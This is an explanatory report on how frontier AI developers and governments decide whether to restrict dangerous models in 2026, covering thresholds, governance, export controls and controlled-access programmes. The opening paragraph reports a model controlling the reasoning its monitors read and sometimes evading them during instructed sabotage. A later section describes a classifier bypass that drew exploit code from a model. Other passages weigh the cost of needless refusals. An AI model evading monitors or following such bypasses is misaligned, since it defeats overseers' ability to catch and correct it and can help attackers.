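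Astra's ability to evade monitoring weakens the case for releasing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. It also sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to carry out sabotage. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests, so the monitors may have less to catch, but OpenAI would find it harder to notice if the model's behaviour got worse.

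A Critical rating now works mainly as a requirement for certain safeguards, and a model with that rating can still be sold widely. In late October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical in cyber, to all paying ChatGPT users on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. Terra has the protections built for Astra. It costs developers $1 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process), half the price of the older GPT-5.6 Terra.

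OpenAI has also held back a model without relying on a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

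CB-2 requires more than significant help. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it enables that team to design and deploy a new weapon, from beginning to end, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The weapon must also be capable of causing a catastrophe at least comparable to COVID-19. A model could save the team months of failed experiments and still fall short of the threshold, because the team would lack a specialist's ability to invent something new.

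The distinction makes sense in principle but is much harder to apply to a real model. To test directly whether the model can substitute for a specialist, researchers would have to compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist, on a safe stand-in for the whole project. No developer seems to have published such a trial. Examiners instead have to infer the answer from test scores and the opinions of experts, who may disagree about which parts of their own knowledge matter.

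The threshold also treats a gradual change as a single step. If a model supplies most of what the specialist knows, the team may need that person for an afternoon instead of a year. That makes recruitment much easier and the project more likely to succeed. A company that waits until a model can fully replace the specialist could miss most of the increase in risk.

Anthropic's earlier wording would have made the Mythos 5 judgement harder to defend. Before 2026, the upper weapons threshold was CBRN-4, which METR quotes as the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. A model could cross it by substantially speeding up existing work, without having to replace anyone. A model that significantly helps well-resourced actors comes close to that description, though whether "significantly" amounts to "substantially" is arguable. Anthropic also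 revised the wording of the newer threshold on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 judgement. It said the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

The standard of proof has changed too. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the current policy, it discusses whether it *believes* a model has crossed one. A company that has just found that its model significantly helps well-resourced actors would struggle to show that the model is far from a threshold concerning those actors, but could more easily defend a belief that the model hasn't crossed it.

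Whether Mythos 5 crossed CB-2 matters less to ordinary users than one might expect. If it had, Anthropic planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and to share information about the most worrying threats with policymakers. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that could stop well-resourced thieves from stealing the weights, but doesn't promise to meet that recommendation alone. The finding that the model gives significant help therefore seems a better guide to how strong the safeguards should be than the conclusion about CB-2.

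### What a wrong decision costs

An invented example shows why it is hard to choose between the two rules of proof. A company is deciding whether to restrict a new model's help with virology for three months. The restriction would cost legitimate researchers $40 million in lost work. If the model has reached the threshold and the company doesn't restrict it, the chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage rises by 1 in 1,000, which is an expected loss of $200 million. The restriction would prevent 80% of that loss.

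| Expected cost | Model is below the threshold | Model has reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | $40 million | $80 million |
| Don't restrict | $0 | $200 million |

Restricting a harmless model wastes $40 million, while failing to restrict a dangerous one costs an extra $120 million. If *p* is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, the two choices have the same expected cost when 40 × (1 − *p*) = 120 × *p*, which gives *p* = 25%. Above that, the company should restrict. With these numbers, it would be a mistake to wait until the danger is "shown" or to restrict a model because of a 5% chance.

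The answer depends heavily on guesses, though. If the extra chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the company should restrict the model when the probability that it has reached the threshold is above 2.5%. If the extra chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $20 million, and the restriction isn't worth its $40 million cost even if the model has certainly reached the threshold. If attackers could switch to a competitor's similar model without safeguards, the restriction might prevent only 20% of the loss, saving at most $40 million, which is exactly what it costs.

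An audit mainly helps estimate *p*. Tests of the safeguards also help estimate the share of harm that a restriction would prevent. But an audit of the model doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack, how much damage they would do, how valuable the blocked research is, or what competitors will release next month. Google DeepMind considers several such factors when it assesses the remaining risk, including the history of similar incidents and the safeguards on other public models, and acknowledges that some of the analysis is subjective.

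The example also leaves out that a company can lift a restriction within days, while nobody can undo an attack. This is a reason to restrict somewhat earlier than the calculation alone would justify, particularly if better evidence will arrive soon. OpenAI followed this logic on 7 August when it paused the riskiest work for a few weeks while it gathered more evidence.

### When the company can move the threshold

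The company that tests a model against a threshold usually wrote the threshold and can rewrite it. Critics worry that the company will do so when the threshold becomes inconvenient, and they often point to Anthropic's 24 February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The few remaining commitments to delay, such as one for when Anthropic has a clear lead, apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so none depends on CB-1 or CB-2.

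Anthropic's main reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It now wants developers to choose their own measures and argue that these contain the risk. It later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

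The first reason has some force because a restriction prevents less harm when attackers have an alternative, as the numerical example shows. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A promise to pause is also most useful when competition makes pausing expensive, which is when the new policy relies most on the company's discretion. OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can survive a pause of a few weeks, although nobody has tested a year-long one.

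OpenAI and Google have left themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's policy, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and limited outside accountability.

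The timing of Anthropic's changes adds to the suspicion. It revised its novel-weapons threshold shortly before the Mythos 5 judgement, and it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied that standard to a model. The narrower standard excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than by stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, and companies often learn what is wrong with a threshold only when a model gets close to it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it found a flaw or because the change was convenient. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and the old versions, so outsiders can at least compare the wordings.

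OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI argued on 30 November that common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals, and said its own pause in September had hurt it competitively. Its first proposed threshold concerns whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A shared threshold would be harder for one company to change quietly, but developers who had agreed it among themselves could still relax it together.

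## Who has the authority to restrict a model?

The company that sets a threshold usually also decides what to release. Outside testers can influence that decision, but only a government or a court can impose one on the company. In June 2026, for example, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch.

### Inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, weighs the test results and makes a recommendation. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any risk that remains after the safeguards. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release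 even if the model met the company's risk thresholds.

A board may struggle to use such a power against a popular chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week.

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy. Until February 2026, the policy required them to send their decision to deploy a model, the report behind it and any outside feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The policy didn't require the board to vote. The 2026 version relies more on published risk reports and still leaves the decision with the company.

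Google DeepMind's framework requires approval from a corporate governance body. The February 2025 version gave three internal councils as examples, including one for the safety of very advanced AI. It didn't specify who could overrule a council, or what the directors of Google's parent company would be told. That makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision than at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose policies assign the decision to particular people.

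### Testers without a veto

Outside evaluators can affect a release only by persuading the people who decide. SecureBio's finding about missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra led to a corrected variant, but OpenAI chose to make the correction. The UK's AISI is in a similar position. Although it is part of the British science ministry, no British law requires a developer to submit a model to it or wait for its assessment.

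The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements with CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. These agreements give CAISI access to models before release, but not the power to block their release.

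Extensive outside testing didn't prevent the dispute over Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards in the weeks before launch. The finding that led to the government's order to suspend access came from a customer.

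### How Anthropic came to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme.

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells Anthropic's models, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites public reporting that a US company had raised the matter with senior officials.

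On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos, including its own employees in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had not ordered a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

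Two weeks of talks followed, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the controls, reports that the letter lifted the controls on Fable 5 too. Mayer Brown's reading of the letter and Anthropic's timeline both contradict this.

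So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, to users the government could identify. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of potential users, and its safety depended entirely on the safeguards in dispute.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. In the 26 June letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he had reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

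### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic thinks the government overreacted. The most serious kind of jailbreak is a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of harmful help, and nobody had found one for Fable 5. The Amazon technique unlocked only one kind of task. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Less capable models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the work with them. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

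This argument about uplift is fairly strong. If an attacker could get the same help from models already on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm. But nearly all the evidence for it comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in getting its models back. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence when the order took effect. Even the best independent support for Anthropic's view is known from the company's own announcement, which reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

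The government's caution is easier to defend when judged by what officials knew on 12 June. A new and unusually capable model had been public for three days, and a credible company had already bypassed its safeguards. Officials could not be sure that the bypass would stay narrow, and they could easily reverse a suspension.

However, the order was badly matched to that danger. A bypass works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access under the order. The order also took Mythos 5 away from foreign defenders, although the reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards. Ordering Anthropic to fix the classifier by a certain date would have addressed the problem more directly. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

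Kahn reports that some observers saw the directive as part of an older dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic, arguing that the company had described its product as a kind of weapon and shouldn't have been surprised that a government treated it as one.

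There was also no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the other two, since asking a model to fix flaws in code takes little skill and many people would think of it. The verdict would depend on how the scale combines the four scores. Letting a low score on the first count most would make sense, because a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools isn't dangerous, however easy it is to use.

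### A doubtful legal power that worked

The Commerce Department can inform a single company by letter that it now needs a licence to export something. Export includes "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Under the directive, access to a model over the internet counted as such a release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that "a considerable stretch", because a user who sends a prompt sees only the answer, never the model's weights or source code. The department's most promising reply is that access might amount to release because it lets people extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the same rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously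 work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not count either.

Mayer Brown adds that the department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The directive also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national. But Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

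Others objected quickly. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office questioned what the new use of export controls would mean for the wider industry. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

None of this helped Anthropic's customers, because the company obeyed within hours and argued afterwards. A government can therefore take a model off the market for weeks on a legal theory that might fail in court. This power is useful in a real emergency but open to abuse. Allies also noticed. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the repeated reversals and notes that the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

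### Executive Order 14409

The administration had announced a gentler process ten days before the directive. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up voluntary government testing of the most capable models. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, several agencies first develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part then gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

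The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, controls the designation, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. But the designation doesn't give the NSA a veto, because the order expressly rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or approval. This limit was a political compromise. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory, and that a later one had a 90-day window.

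Two kinds of model could escape the process. The first is a model that is dangerous in biology but weak in cyber, which might never qualify because the benchmark measures only hacking. The second is a model that a company uses only internally. The America First Policy Institute estimates that such models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, and cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing export controls. The institute wants companies to disclose a model as soon as it matches or beats their best existing one, whether or not they plan to release it. This would close a gap, since a thief or a malicious employee could take or misuse a model before its release. It would also involve the government much earlier in research, which may be why the order focuses on release.

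The agencies finished the framework on time, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House confirmed this on 3 August but didn't disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date. More than five weeks later, it still hadn't published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say who took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell what standard the model had to meet, or what would have happened if it had failed.

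### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI had accepted a more visible limit in June. On the 26th, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these partners as government-approved. The developer's announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, refers only to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials may have been told who the partners were without choosing them, so it is unclear how much control the government had over the list.

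OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do, and it limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards broader availability in the coming weeks. No public order compelled it to agree. But its main competitor had just lost two products overnight, and Mayer Brown points out that other developers could face the same treatment if the department extended its reasoning. A request from a government with that power is hard to refuse, so the voluntary process may have restricted GPT-5.6 about as effectively as an order would have, without giving OpenAI a formal decision to challenge in court.

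### From the accord to a possible law

Since September, the administration has mostly relied on the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, an internal team to check that those controls work, and an independent external auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim to have an independent board committee at each company review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

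Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force on AI, wants the government to be the "cop on the beat". In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. Reporting would help officials find out about a dangerous model sooner, but they would still need separate authority to restrict it.

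A bill in Congress would let the NSA set conditions on a model's release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

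The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means an understaffed agency would approve models by default. Sixty days should be enough for most of the tests described so far, but not for a laboratory trial with human participants.

### Powers in Europe and the American states

The European Commission has a clearer power to stop a model than any US agency. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

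This is mainly a power to act after release, because a developer can launch a model in Europe without waiting for the Commission's approval. It also applies only to the European market. A company could switch a model off for Europeans and keep selling it elsewhere, which would do little to protect Europe from a cyberattack or a pandemic that began somewhere else. A large developer might still prefer to fix the problem everywhere, since losing the European market would be expensive.

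The American states rely on publication, reporting and penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A court can therefore enforce what was a voluntary safety policy. But a company can still rewrite its framework, and $1 million is a small sum for a company valued at hundreds of billions.

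New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires similar publication, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Illinois has its own audit and reporting law. Such laws can punish a company that hides a danger or breaks its published rules, but they don't require developers to get a state's permission before releasing a model. A company that honestly reported a dangerous ability and followed a weak framework might therefore face no restriction.

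### Who should have the last word?

The case for letting companies decide is that they know their models best and can act immediately. OpenAI paused its riskiest work on Astra as soon as it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability, though no law required it to. A company can also tighten a single classifier, while the government's first attempt at a restriction took two entire products away from everyone. The case against is that a company is judging its own product against its own threshold, often while a competitor prepares a launch.

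OpenAI and Anthropic themselves don't argue for complete discretion. OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, on a mandatory basis, and has also called for independent audits. The Decoder notes that this would also suit OpenAI commercially, because large companies can afford reviews more easily than small ones, and cheap Chinese models might lose access to the US market. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It wrote this in its statement objecting to the 12 June directive, so its complaint was about how the government had acted and on what evidence, not about the power itself.

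Government approval makes most sense where the evidence is secret. The NSA can compare a model with classified knowledge of what hostile states can already do, and it has no product to sell. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace it. The danger is favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Fable 5 case shows how little a company could do about such treatment, though it doesn't prove that any has occurred. A law that required written reasons and allowed a quick appeal would reduce the risk considerably.

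Independent auditors could be a check on both companies and governments, since they don't have to share the interests of either. The auditors under the White House accord will start from a weak position, because the companies hire them and no law obliges anyone to act on what they find. Auditors without a veto can still influence decisions if their findings reach a body that has one, such as a board committee or the European Commission. It would help if auditors had to report serious disagreements directly to that body, so that the management they criticise couldn't filter the findings.

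The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has asked the White House to publish its testing framework. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the rest of the framework. It could withhold the questions and still publish who sets the threshold, how the White House chooses trusted partners, what happens to a model that fails, and how a developer can object.

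## Who is allowed to use the restricted capability?

A company that restricts a capability still has to decide whether anyone may use it. Blocking everyone would be simplest, but it would also stop people from using the capability for valuable work. For example, OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security teams, and company officials say it found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's owners have since patched them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

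Companies therefore use controlled access. Each company decides who qualifies and how to check their identity and intended use. It also decides which refusals to relax for them, which requests to keep blocking, what to record, and how to withdraw access. These choices depend on one another. For example, recording every conversation lets a company catch some vetting mistakes later, so a company that keeps no records has to get the vetting right at the start.

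*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the idea back to 2019, when OpenAI, worried about disinformation, released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners.

### What needless refusals cost

The main argument for controlled access is that safeguards for the general public block much harmless work, as LatchBio's and SecureBio's tests showed in biology. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports a similar problem in computer security, where many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

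Many chatbots won't say which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of a TIME article. A scientist tracking new variants might need the answer, but someone who wanted to make the virus worse would ask the same question. James Diggans, who oversees policy and biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called such refusals frustrating but thought they were the right decision.

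Even a good classifier blocks many harmless questions, because attackers are so rare. If 100 of a million questions about dual-use biology come from people planning harm, a classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 5% of the harmless ones would stop 95 harmful questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. If approved researchers ask 60% of the harmless questions, exempting them from the classifier would prevent about 30,000 needless refusals. But if two of the harmful questions also come from approved accounts, the model would answer both, and the classifier would probably have caught them.

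Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage two answers could do. The number of harmful questions from approved accounts is also hard to estimate, because people who want the restricted capability have a reason to seek approval, and some of them may intend harm.

Refusals disrupt long tasks more than short ones. If each harmless request has an independent 5% chance of being blocked, a project of 20 requests has only a 36% chance of finishing without an interruption. In reality, a virologist would get many refusals and an ecologist hardly any. An average refusal rate therefore understates the disruption to scientists whose work is closest to the dangerous subjects, including many who prepare for pandemics.

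### How OpenAI approves users of GPT-Rosalind-6

GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October 2026, is an unusually pure example of controlled access. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the public product, but refuses far fewer questions about biological risk, so the difference must come from something outside the weights, such as instructions that accompany each request or classifiers with different settings. The ability that OpenAI reserves for approved biologists is therefore also present in GPT-6 Astra, and only that product's safeguards keep other users from reaching it.

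The model still refuses approved users' requests for help making biological weapons. Infobae (2026) reports that it refused 9.4% of OpenAI's biological-risk questions, compared with 1.8% for the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI may have wanted a stricter limit because the new model is more capable, so its answers could do more damage.

To qualify, an organisation must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and internal controls over who uses it. OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance checks on applicants outside government. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the programme's preview period, required applicants to have procedures for reporting misconduct, protection against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. Applicants also had to limit access to people with an approved need and remove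 it promptly when necessary. The person who submitted the form had to pass a government ID check.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that even after an organisation is approved, an owner or administrator must separately accept the terms and authorise activation. In company workspaces, OpenAI recommends leaving the model off by default and enabling it only for approved users. API use needs separate approval. Customers also can't build the model into a product for outsiders, since that would give access to people OpenAI hasn't checked.

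OpenAI divides approved organisations into two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses the older 5.5 model with its own safeguards. The Research tier includes GPT-Rosalind-6 and requires additional review. OpenAI monitors Research less strictly than Discovery, so the additional review partly replaces later monitoring. This makes sense if the review works, but someone who deceived the reviewers would get the stronger model with less monitoring.

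OpenAI also requires customers to have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs experiments, publications or important decisions. This mainly protects against mistakes. Plausible but wrong advice seems to have held back the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, and an experienced reviewer could catch some of it. The rule protects less against misuse, because the customer supplies the reviewer. A reviewer might notice a colleague's suspicious project, but a dishonest organisation could skip the review.

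### Governments and biodefence

Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. OpenAI opened it to selected US government and allied partners on 29 May 2026. An agency's identity is fairly easy to verify, so the limit on uses matters more. That limit is also harder to enforce, because studying a new threat to defend against it can involve much of the same work as creating one.

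On the same day, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives outside developers free use of the model to build defensive tools such as early-warning systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names partners across the two efforts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working on medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to screen altered enzymes, partly to understand emerging threats. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is using the model as it works to produce epidemic vaccines within 100 days.

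*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI briefed the White House and several agencies on its approach. But President Trump had just postponed an executive order on government review of new models, and he didn't sign a version until four days after the launch. Buntz therefore describes OpenAI as setting its own terms for early government access in biology, which meant that a private company was deciding which public agencies could use one of the strongest tools for their mission.

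### Project Glasswing and two versions of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and instead provided it to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing. Qiaeru's blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) puts the founding group at about a dozen, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations followed, and by June the programme had reached 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

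Starting with companies like these is an efficient way to help defenders, since fixing a flaw in their software protects a huge number of people. It also leaves Anthropic with few accounts to watch. But the makers of less famous software have to wait, even though their software may be easier to break into.

Anthropic's later models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards and users, so they allow an unusually direct comparison between public and controlled access. Fable, the public model, depends for its safety on classifiers sorting each request correctly. Mythos, the controlled one, has fewer safeguards, so its safety depends much more on whether Anthropic judges each customer correctly.

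Anyone who learns a way past Fable's classifiers can use it, but may get only one narrow kind of help. Someone who gets hold of a Mythos account can get much of what Fable would block without having to bypass classifiers. That breach starts with a single user, though, and Anthropic can close the account quickly if it notices.

### Daybreak's tiers

OpenAI's cyber programme accepts applications from a much wider group. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an earlier version that let approved customers use GPT-5.5 for eligible security work. The specialised models were harder to get, and in June 2026 CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI now says that "thousands"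 of security professionals take part in Daybreak.

The table shows what each tier unlocked at the end of November, according to OpenAI.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
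| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to more defenders through Blue, but nearly three months after the release, an organisation with only Blue approval still got standard safeguards. According to Qiaeru, the public Astra can review code and patch flaws but won't write even a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. Defenders often want that proof before they spend time on a repair.

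Blue can add little even on the models it covers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
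| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

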